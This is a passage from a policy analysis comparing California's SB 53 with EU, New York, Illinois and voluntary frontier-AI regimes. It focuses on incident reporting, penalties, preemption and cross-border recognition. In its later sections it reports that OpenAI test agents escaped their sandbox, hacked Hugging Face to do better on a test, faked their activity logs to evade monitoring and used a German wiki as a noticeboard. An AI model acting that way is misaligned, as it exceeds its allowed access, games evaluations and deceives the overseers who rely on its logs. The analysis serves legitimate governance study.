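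The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) notes in its opening findings that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. The Legislature therefore made frameworks compulsory, but let each developer decide how much risk to accept. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down.

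### Two tiers of developer

The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any fine-tuning or other training after the main run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must:

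- publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new model, giving such details as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk;
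- refrain from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report, with their results and the part outsiders played;
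- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- avoid materially false statements about whether it follows its framework;
- give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

Under SB 53, a developer's revenue determines which duties it has, so a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would still have to report incidents. CSIS instead describes the law as covering only developers above the revenue threshold and applying from January 2027, but that date is the statute's deadline for state agencies to deliver their first annual reports.

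A smaller frontier developer that breached SB 53 would not face a fine under it, because section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code limits the law's civil penalties to large frontier developers. The state's Attorney General might sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general, but this appears untested for a breach of SB 53.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which companies the law covers. CSIS lists three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and infers that only xAI and OpenAI would qualify. That is probably too few, because developers seldom publish their computing figures and the law also covers training runs that have only just begun. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify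 them. Only the Legislature can change them, whereas the European Commission can designate a smaller model itself.

### Catastrophes and reportable incidents

SB 53 addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A model that helped a government manipulate an election would not meet these criteria, though the EU's code of practice covers manipulation.

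SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents before a catastrophe occurs, but the threshold is still high. They must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm has occurred. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. CalMatters leaves out the deception case when it describes the law as requiring reports only where there is death, injury or actual catastrophe.

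The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 apparently injured nobody, so SB 53 may not have required the companies to report them, although both companies told the European Commission. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

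### A binding framework that the developer can rewrite

SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, including thresholds that the developer chooses. The Assembly committee explained that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could address outside assessors in its framework by stating that it does not use any.

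The developer can also change the framework, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the new version or the justification, and the new version may be weaker than the old one.

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, moves to San Francisco and publishes a framework under which it will withhold any model that helps novices make a pathogen. Its next model turns out to give such help. If Larch releases the model anyway, it breaks the law and the Attorney General can sue. But if Larch first amends the framework to allow release with extra monitoring, the release complies with the framework, and Larch has up to 30 days to publish its reasons for the change. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and California had no power under the law to refuse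 the change.

The law still adds a good deal to a pledge. A company can withdraw a voluntary framework, but a large developer in California must always have one, even if it never promised anything. The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that the law creates "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". A careful developer has good reason to want this, because its competitors can no longer save money by publishing nothing.

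Breaches are also easier to punish under SB 53 than under consumer protection law. California's Attorney General only has to show that a large developer did not comply with its framework, not that a broken promise was likely to mislead customers. False statements are a separate violation, although a developer has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

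Whistleblowers could make breaches easier to discover. An employee responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The final amendments removed this protection for contractors, which is a significant gap if a developer hires outside firms to run its safety tests.

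A foreign authority would see little of the information California collects this way. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The law allows state officials to share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies. Developers may also redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, provided they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

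SB 53 passes a simple test of legal force because its duties are binding. It would probably fail the stricter version that the European Commission applied to Singapore's clearing houses, because California cannot reject or change a developer's framework.

### One million dollars or six hundred million

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and a court sets the amount based on how serious the violation is. If Larch had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, California's maximum for one violation would be 0.005% of turnover, while the EU could fine it up to 3%, or $600 million.

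A developer could still face a large fine for many violations. The statute does not specify how to count them, so a court might have to decide whether a developer that skipped a required test for six months had committed one violation or many. Larch would have to commit 600 violations, each fined at the maximum, to reach the EU ceiling.

The EU figure is also only a ceiling. Even so, California's $1 million penalty is small compared with what a developer gains by breaking its framework. If a week's launch delay cost Larch just 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $3.8 million. A lawsuit would bring bad publicity and expose internal documents, which may worry a developer more than the fine. FATF's assessors, who look for proportionate and dissuasive sanctions, would probably find $1 million too low for a company of Larch's size.

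An earlier draft set the penalty at $10 million. According to the Assembly committee, the amendments that cut it to $1 million also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Some industry groups still opposed the bill.

### California's case against OpenAI

The most prominent California enforcement action on frontier AI safety so far relies on much older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office is also monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with state law.

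Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither article mentions SB 53.

The first claim concerns OpenAI's public statements about safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, after assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. If a court agrees that those assurances were deceptive, the case will show that a state can enforce at least some safety promises without a frontier AI law. The nuisance claim concerns the danger that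 OpenAI's testing allegedly created, so it would not depend on the company's promises.

IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count of such incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified.

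Bonta is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which is less than SB 53 allows. He also wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those remedies, which SB 53's penalty clause does not provide, could matter far more than the penalty. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### What New York and Illinois change

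New York passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53, but amended it to resemble SB 53 before it took effect. According to CSIS, the final version uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois also follows the California model in most respects. The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines for reporting incidents and their requirements for outside evaluation.

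| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

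New York's shorter deadline will benefit people elsewhere, because a developer that has investigated an incident within 72 hours can easily report it to California too. But the New York law lost several of its strongest provisions before it was final. CSIS reports that earlier versions would have required outside evaluation, protected whistleblowers and prohibited developers from deploying models that were too dangerous.

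Illinois goes further on supervision. Evaluators must identify any failure to comply in a written report, and they can face penalties if they neglect their duties. CSIS worries that this could discourage independent researchers from evaluating models. That risk is real because so few people have the skills, but an auditor with no duties could too easily approve whatever the client wanted.

An Illinois audit, like Responsible Care certification, could confirm that a developer followed its own rules even if those rules were too lax. The audits would be more persuasive to a foreign authority if the auditors also reported how demanding each framework was.

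### California's plans for auditors and shutdowns

In 2026, California regulated AI auditors before requiring developers to hire them. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The White House accord requires its signatories to hire auditors but sets no such standards for them.

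In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect faster and to recommend new ones. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November, with advice from four outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) explains that the state, not the companies, would set minimum standards for developers. California would also gain the power to limit the use of AI systems to design their successors.

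Licensed auditors would turn the state's standards into tests. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that developers would have to give auditors sufficient access to their models, and that regulators would receive the unredacted findings. The state could order a developer to shut a model down immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would stay in force during the challenge unless a judge suspended it.

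The report also considers who should choose the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs so the labs keep working with them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts suggest state officials might assign auditors to companies. The experts would also shorten the normal deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

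These changes would fix most of the weaknesses that a strict foreign authority would find in SB 53. The state would decide at least part of what counts as safe enough, and it could act before a catastrophe. But the recommendations have no legal effect until the Legislature enacts them, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will soon replace Newsom. California has also weakened similar proposals before, when it dropped compulsory audits from SB 53.

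Some in the industry support tougher rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to add requirements to SB 53. This request does not mean that OpenAI would support giving a state official the power to shut off its models.

### Agreement on method but not on scope

All nine texts that CSIS compared require publishing a framework and managing risk. All but Anthropic's proposal for legislation also require security against theft or misuse, and all but the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments protect whistleblowers.

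The texts differ much more in scope. CSIS identifies four differences: which businesses have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count and how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have regulated both AI developers and companies that rent out computing power. A developer could use the same procedures for California and the EU, but would have to apply them to more models in the EU because its scope is wider.

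This agreement is weaker evidence of comparability than it first appears, because only four of the nine texts have binding law behind them: the three state statutes and, through the AI Act, the EU's code of practice. Of the other five, two are voluntary, two are bills that had not passed when CSIS completed its analysis, and one, SB 1047, never became law.

CSIS also describes a "lock-in effect", in which legislators copied SB 53 once it had passed in a form that industry could accept. The bills became more alike partly by dropping their most controversial provisions. CSIS calls the remaining provisions the minimum that the people involved could agree on.

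The Seoul commitments include a promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous, which is one of the provisions that legislators dropped. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no general prohibition of this kind, so on this point the voluntary commitment is stricter than the statutes. SB 53 can partly close the gap, because a large developer that writes the Seoul promise into its framework must keep it, at least until it rewrites the framework.

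The consensus is also still changing. CSIS found that shutdown powers had lost support, but its analysis ended in June 2026. By November, after the summer's break-ins, California's experts were recommending shutdown powers.

### Can three states qualify a country?

A foreign authority assessing the United States would have to decide how much credit the country deserves for laws in three states. California's law matters far more than the state's share of the population would suggest. The Independent reports that 32 of the top 50 AI companies are in California, and that California companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI make most of the leading models.

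SB 53 also protects people outside California. A large developer's framework must cover its frontier models wherever customers use them, so the law works much like a national one for companies already in the state, and users in Ohio or Norway may benefit from the same safeguards as users in Los Angeles.

SB 53's reach over developers outside California is less certain. Its definition of a frontier developer does not mention location, so the law as written could apply to a company in Texas or China that offers its models to Californians. But unlike EU law, SB 53 does not require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative, and the Attorney General could struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the state. American courts also limit how far one state can regulate conduct in another. A developer that stayed out of all three states might escape their laws while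 selling its models abroad, and a foreign authority would then have no American frontier law covering that developer to rely on.

A bill similar to SB 53 failed in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed the same developer thresholds and similar duties. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

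The federal government can also override some of SB 53's protections. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Safe Harbor had a similar weakness. A foreign authority might accept these exceptions for military work but would want to know whether the same contracts could loosen safeguards on models its citizens use.

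American states cannot make treaties, so the federal government would normally present the country's case to a club of countries. It would have to rely on state laws that the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override.

### The threat of preemption

Federal law could preempt these laws altogether, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where it is preempted. But Congress has not passed a statute overriding state frontier AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

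President Trump then tried executive action with a December 2025 order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

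The FTC voted on 1 July to seek comments on a draft policy statement about state AI laws. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted to the extent that it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state laws this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). His argument is strong because an order to federal officials does not by itself repeal a state statute.

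Pressure can weaken a state law even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court decided the cases. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The Colorado law was not specific to frontier models, but a foreign authority that had relied on it would have lost those protections within months.

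Congress has more power to preempt, and its proposals have changed quickly. The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to CSIS, the draft built on the same elements as the state laws and included independent verification. It would therefore have replaced state rules with federal ones rather than simply removing them.

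State legislators still objected to the freeze. Fiefia and 202 colleagues from 42 states warned in a letter that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state protections. Fiefia told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argued for one national standard because companies struggle with conflicting state rules. His concern is reasonable, but the three frontier laws are similar enough that following all of them should be a modest burden for companies with revenue above $500 million.

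Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more developed bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations and would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which include most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. She has not yet released the full text, and it is unclear who would decide whether a state law was more protective.

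The November elections make the revised version more plausible. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. Their majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so they would still need Trump's agreement or many Republican votes.

A federal minimum would strengthen an American claim to comparability more than another state law would. It would cover developers in all fifty states, and the federal government could present it abroad as its own policy. If Congress instead overrides the state laws with weaker duties, a foreign authority that had accepted SB 53 as comparable would have to reconsider its decision, even if no developer had changed its conduct.

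## The regimes compared, and the case for partial recognition

The table below compares the EU regime, the two sets of White House commitments, the British arrangement and SB 53 on the same five questions.

| Question | EU AI Act and code | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 | British arrangement | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Models that the Act presumes, or the Commission decides, pose systemic risk; severe and societal risks | The most powerful generative models of 16 signatories | Frontier models of six signatories; mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | The most capable models of the Seoul signatories, and any other model the institute can obtain | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; catastrophes with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
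| Substance | Evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Test models, share information, protect weights; no limit on risk | Internal controls, audits and board oversight; companies set the standards | Set thresholds and withhold a model that exceeds them; companies choose the thresholds | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents |
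| Legal force | Binding law; signing the code is optional | None of its own; consumer protection law may apply | None of its own; consumer protection law may apply | None of its own; consumer protection and negligence law may apply | Binding law, but developers can rewrite their frameworks |
| Supervision and sanctions | AI Office; fines of up to 3% of turnover | Nobody checks; no penalty | An auditor the company chooses; no penalty | A public institute, if the developer agrees; no penalty | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
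| Permanence | EU legislators can amend the Act; companies can leave the code but not the Act | Companies can withdraw | Companies can withdraw; a new president can ignore it | Companies can withdraw; ministers can close the institute | The Legislature can amend it; Congress can preempt it |

SB 53 is law, like the EU regime and unlike the pledges. But according to California's own officials, it required no more of OpenAI than the pledges did when OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026.

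### The break-in at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help them do well in the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* dates their activity to between 9 and 13 July and reports that they accessed five customer datasets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they also copied four private code repositories. Nobody appears to have been hurt.

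Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that OpenAI took days to connect the attack to its test.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed that models in testing were reaching the internet. On 27 June, its staff looked into an alert and decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

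Several models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. OpenAI said the main model was an internal research model that it had never released. Whether a model has been released matters a great deal under European law, though it makes little difference to the victim.

### Was a report due in Europe?

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI has signed the whole code of practice, which requires an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A breach can count even if no one dies or is injured. If intruders enter a company's production systems and copy its private code, that is surely a breach, and most people would call it serious.

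It is less certain that the reporting duty applied to these models. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably did not. He relies on the Act's Article 2(8) exemption for testing before release and reads the duty as covering only models already on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes the opposite view of this incident but warns that future incidents may fall outside the Act. The Commission holds that the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

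OpenAI's case for not reporting the attack would have been weaker than Küsters suggests, because a released model also took part. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI already had reporting duties for it. Had the research model acted alone, the case would have depended on whether those duties cover unreleased models, which no court has decided. Küsters notes that aviation authorities investigate accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones, and suggests that the Commission clarify the matter through the code or in guidance.

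The Indian Express reported that OpenAI told the Commission about the attack before the public knew. OpenAI probably met the five-day deadline if the period began when it discovered that its agents were responsible. It was weeks late if the period began with the escapes in May, although reaching the internet is not necessarily a breach of anyone else's security.

If OpenAI had said nothing, the Commission could not have fined it in July, because its power to fine developers of these models began on 2 August. A developer that kept silent today would risk the full European penalty if the duty applied. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a large fine.

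Two other incidents show how much the duty depends on the word "serious". Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that nothing was stolen, nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, and it was unclear which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

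According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, OpenAI had not formally reported another incident, involving the software repository RubyGems, when Euractiv asked the Commission about it. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. The Commission provides a template for such reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may encourage developers to report doubtful cases, but a published severity threshold would help more.

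### Why California required no report

SB 53's 15-day deadline applies only to critical safety incidents. The California Legislature defined four kinds. Three require death, injury or catastrophic damage, none of which appears to have happened at Hugging Face. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local also quotes a spokesperson for the office, who said SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

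The fourth category is more arguable than Snow's answer suggests. METR's investigators reported later in August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds like deception to get around monitoring. The law does exclude some evaluations, but only in the deception category and only when the test is designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

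A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI owed California a report once it knew about the altered logs. The lawyer would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, and a court might well find that too speculative. If a report was due, the penalty for withholding it was at most $1 million.

SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the AI Act does. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, whether or not the model is released. The reporting form must also include a question about whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. SB 53 therefore covered OpenAI's research model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, but it probably didn't cover the harm. The AI Act covers that kind of harm, though it may not cover the model.

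A foreign authority could easily miss this if it compared only deadlines. California requires a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, which is shorter than any deadline in the EU's code. But that deadline applies only to incidents that the law makes reportable.

### What the voluntary arrangements required

In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards. Telling Hugging Face and the public what had happened was consistent with this promise. But the commitments do not specify who must receive a report on a particular incident or when, and they include no penalty for failing to report.

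The accord did not exist until September. If it had been in force, OpenAI's internal team and outside auditor would have reported to a committee of the company's board, and their reports might not have reached anyone outside the company. The Super Intelligence Force's demand for incident reports came even later and has no clear legal basis.

Britain could not have demanded a report either. The Seoul commitments would at most have called for OpenAI to report to the American government. If the AI Security Institute had tested the research model beforehand, it might have known how well the model could hack, but it would still have depended on OpenAI to learn of the attack.

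General law can punish some failures to disclose, though slowly. According to IBTimes UK, California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. The allegation is unproven, and many of the undisclosed cases may have been trivial. Still, investigators with a subpoena apparently learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had.

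Under an outcome test, OpenAI would get some credit for reporting an attack that several regimes did not require it to report. How much is debatable, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Küsters thinks the companies' openness deserves recognition but calls it "a weak foundation for a security regime".

### California's own equivalence clause

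The section of SB 53 on incident reports also contains an equivalence test. It uses deemed compliance, which means that a firm counts as meeting one law because it meets another named standard. The procedure, in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, has four steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must contain standards for reporting critical incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
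2. A developer that wants to follow the federal document instead of California's reporting rules tells the office.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with its reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer fails to meet that standard, it violates SB 53.
4. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration. The office must also revoke the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

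This clause would let California accept guidance, which usually has no legal force of its own. Suppose CAISI, the federal testing body, publishes guidance in which it asks developers to report critical incidents to it within ten days, but it has no power to punish those who don't. California designates the guidance, and Larch, the hypothetical developer, declares that it will comply. Larch then reports an incident on the twelfth day.

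CAISI can do nothing about the delay, but California's Attorney General can sue. Larch has broken California law even though twelve days would have met the state's own 15-day rule. California law thus attaches a penalty to a federal standard. FATF similarly allows a country to put a requirement in one document and the sanction for breaching it in another.

This differs from accepting a voluntary regime as comparable. California would only have to find the federal guidance good enough as a standard, because it could enforce that standard itself. It would not have to believe that developers follow the guidance out of goodwill, or that a federal agency would punish them if they did not.

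The EU's code of practice is also voluntary and backed by a binding law, but the fines are for breaking the law, not the code. Under California's clause, failing to meet the chosen federal standard is itself a violation.

The clause covers only incident reporting and accepts only federal documents, so California could not use it to recognise the EU's code or a developer's own promise. The Office of Emergency Services does not appear to have designated any document as of early December 2026.

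The White House accord would probably not qualify. It is an agreement between the president and six companies, which is hard to describe as federal guidance, and it does not appear to set standards for incident reports. The Super Intelligence Force's demand for reports is a better candidate. If the force turned the demand into written guidance, with definitions and deadlines at least as strict as California's, the state could make it enforceable against any large developer that opted in.

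The federal document does not have to require reports to California, so the state could end up enforcing a duty to report to someone else. If Larch never sent its report to CAISI, California might not find out unless CAISI or an employee told it. A state that imposes the penalty also needs access to the reports, or at least a promise from the authority that receives them to pass on signs of a breach.

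### Recognising one duty at a time

A foreign authority could adapt this method. Country A could examine the text of Larch's promise to report incidents to Country B's testing institute and let Larch follow that promise instead of Country A's own reporting rules. Larch would have to agree that breaking the promise would also break Country A's law. Country A would not have to declare Country B's regime comparable or accept Larch's promises on any other subject.

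This would work only if Country A had some leverage over Larch. A fine means little to a company with no assets in the country, so Country A might need to require a local representative or have the power to suspend sales. It would also need to prevent Larch from changing its reporting promise unilaterally, so it would have to require notice of any change and be able to refuse it, as Singapore's regulator can with changes to its clearing houses' rules.

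Incident reporting and safety tests are good candidates for recognition. Two governments can use the same facts about an incident, and a competent laboratory's findings about a model do not depend on which country asked for them. Decisions about how much risk is acceptable are poor candidates, because no common threshold exists and a government that accepts a developer's own limit lets the developer make the most important decision.

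CSIS sees the agreement among existing texts as a "path forward on international harmonization". Anthropic offered its transparency proposal as a model for state, federal or international law. Both ideas would make duty-by-duty recognition easier, because governments could compare provisions that already have similar wording. Neither organization is asking foreign governments to accept voluntary commitments.

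Rules with similar headings can still differ greatly in substance. If the EU had accepted California's incident-reporting rules as equivalent because both regimes require prompt reports to a public authority, then on the view of California's officials, OpenAI would have faced no reporting deadline after the Hugging Face break-in. An assessor should therefore test both sets of rules on real incidents before recognising either. The German wiki and RubyGems cases would also be good tests because they are closer to the borderline.

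Recognition is also unnecessary for some duties. CSIS reports that American bills generally require developers to keep compliance records for a model's life plus five years, while the AI Act requires ten years. A developer can satisfy both by keeping records for whichever period is longer. Partial recognition is worthwhile mainly where rules conflict, or where doing the work twice is expensive or exposes secrets to more people.

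### Recognition with an expiry date

A second design would recognise a foreign arrangement for a limited time. The EU has done this with British clearing houses under EMIR. For example, a government could accept another country's voluntary testing arrangement for a year while its legislature considered a bill, and the recognition would end unless renewed.

The expiry date puts the burden on the country that wants recognition. Under California's clause, by contrast, the designation continues until the Office of Emergency Services concludes that the federal document no longer qualifies. The office is then required, not just permitted, to revoke it, but someone must first notice the problem and be willing to act. The European Commission found serious faults in Safe Harbor in 2013 but left it in force. If Safe Harbor had needed renewal that year, the Commission would at least have had to defend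 continuing it.

Recognition periods for frontier AI should be short. Anthropic published five new versions of its framework in 2026, and a model's abilities can change more between two annual reviews than a bank's risks usually do. But if recognition lasts only a few months, developers gain little from it and officials spend their time on renewals. A one-year term might work better if it ends early when the developer weakens a promise or conceals an incident.

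Expiry dates can also be hard to enforce. By the end of the year, hospitals and businesses in Country A may rely on Larch's models, and letting recognition lapse would hurt them as well as Larch, so ministers would be tempted to extend it once more. Country A could reduce that temptation by announcing in advance what would happen on expiry, such as a return to its ordinary reporting rules rather than a ban on sales.

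### Recognition conditional on audits

Country A could also accept a developer's promises only as long as an independent auditor confirmed that the developer was keeping them. This would suit the White House accord, whose signatories already have to hire outside auditors. An audit alone would not be enough for the foreign authority, though, because a company can decide what its auditor may look at.

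The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine what its agents had done. According to Mission Local, they agreed to limit their study to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and fixes had worked.

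The two organisations still produced valuable evidence, including the finding about altered logs, and OpenAI did not have to give them access. But an authority checking whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises would have needed answers to the questions the organisations agreed not to ask. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the report was good but did not really address the company's organisational failures.

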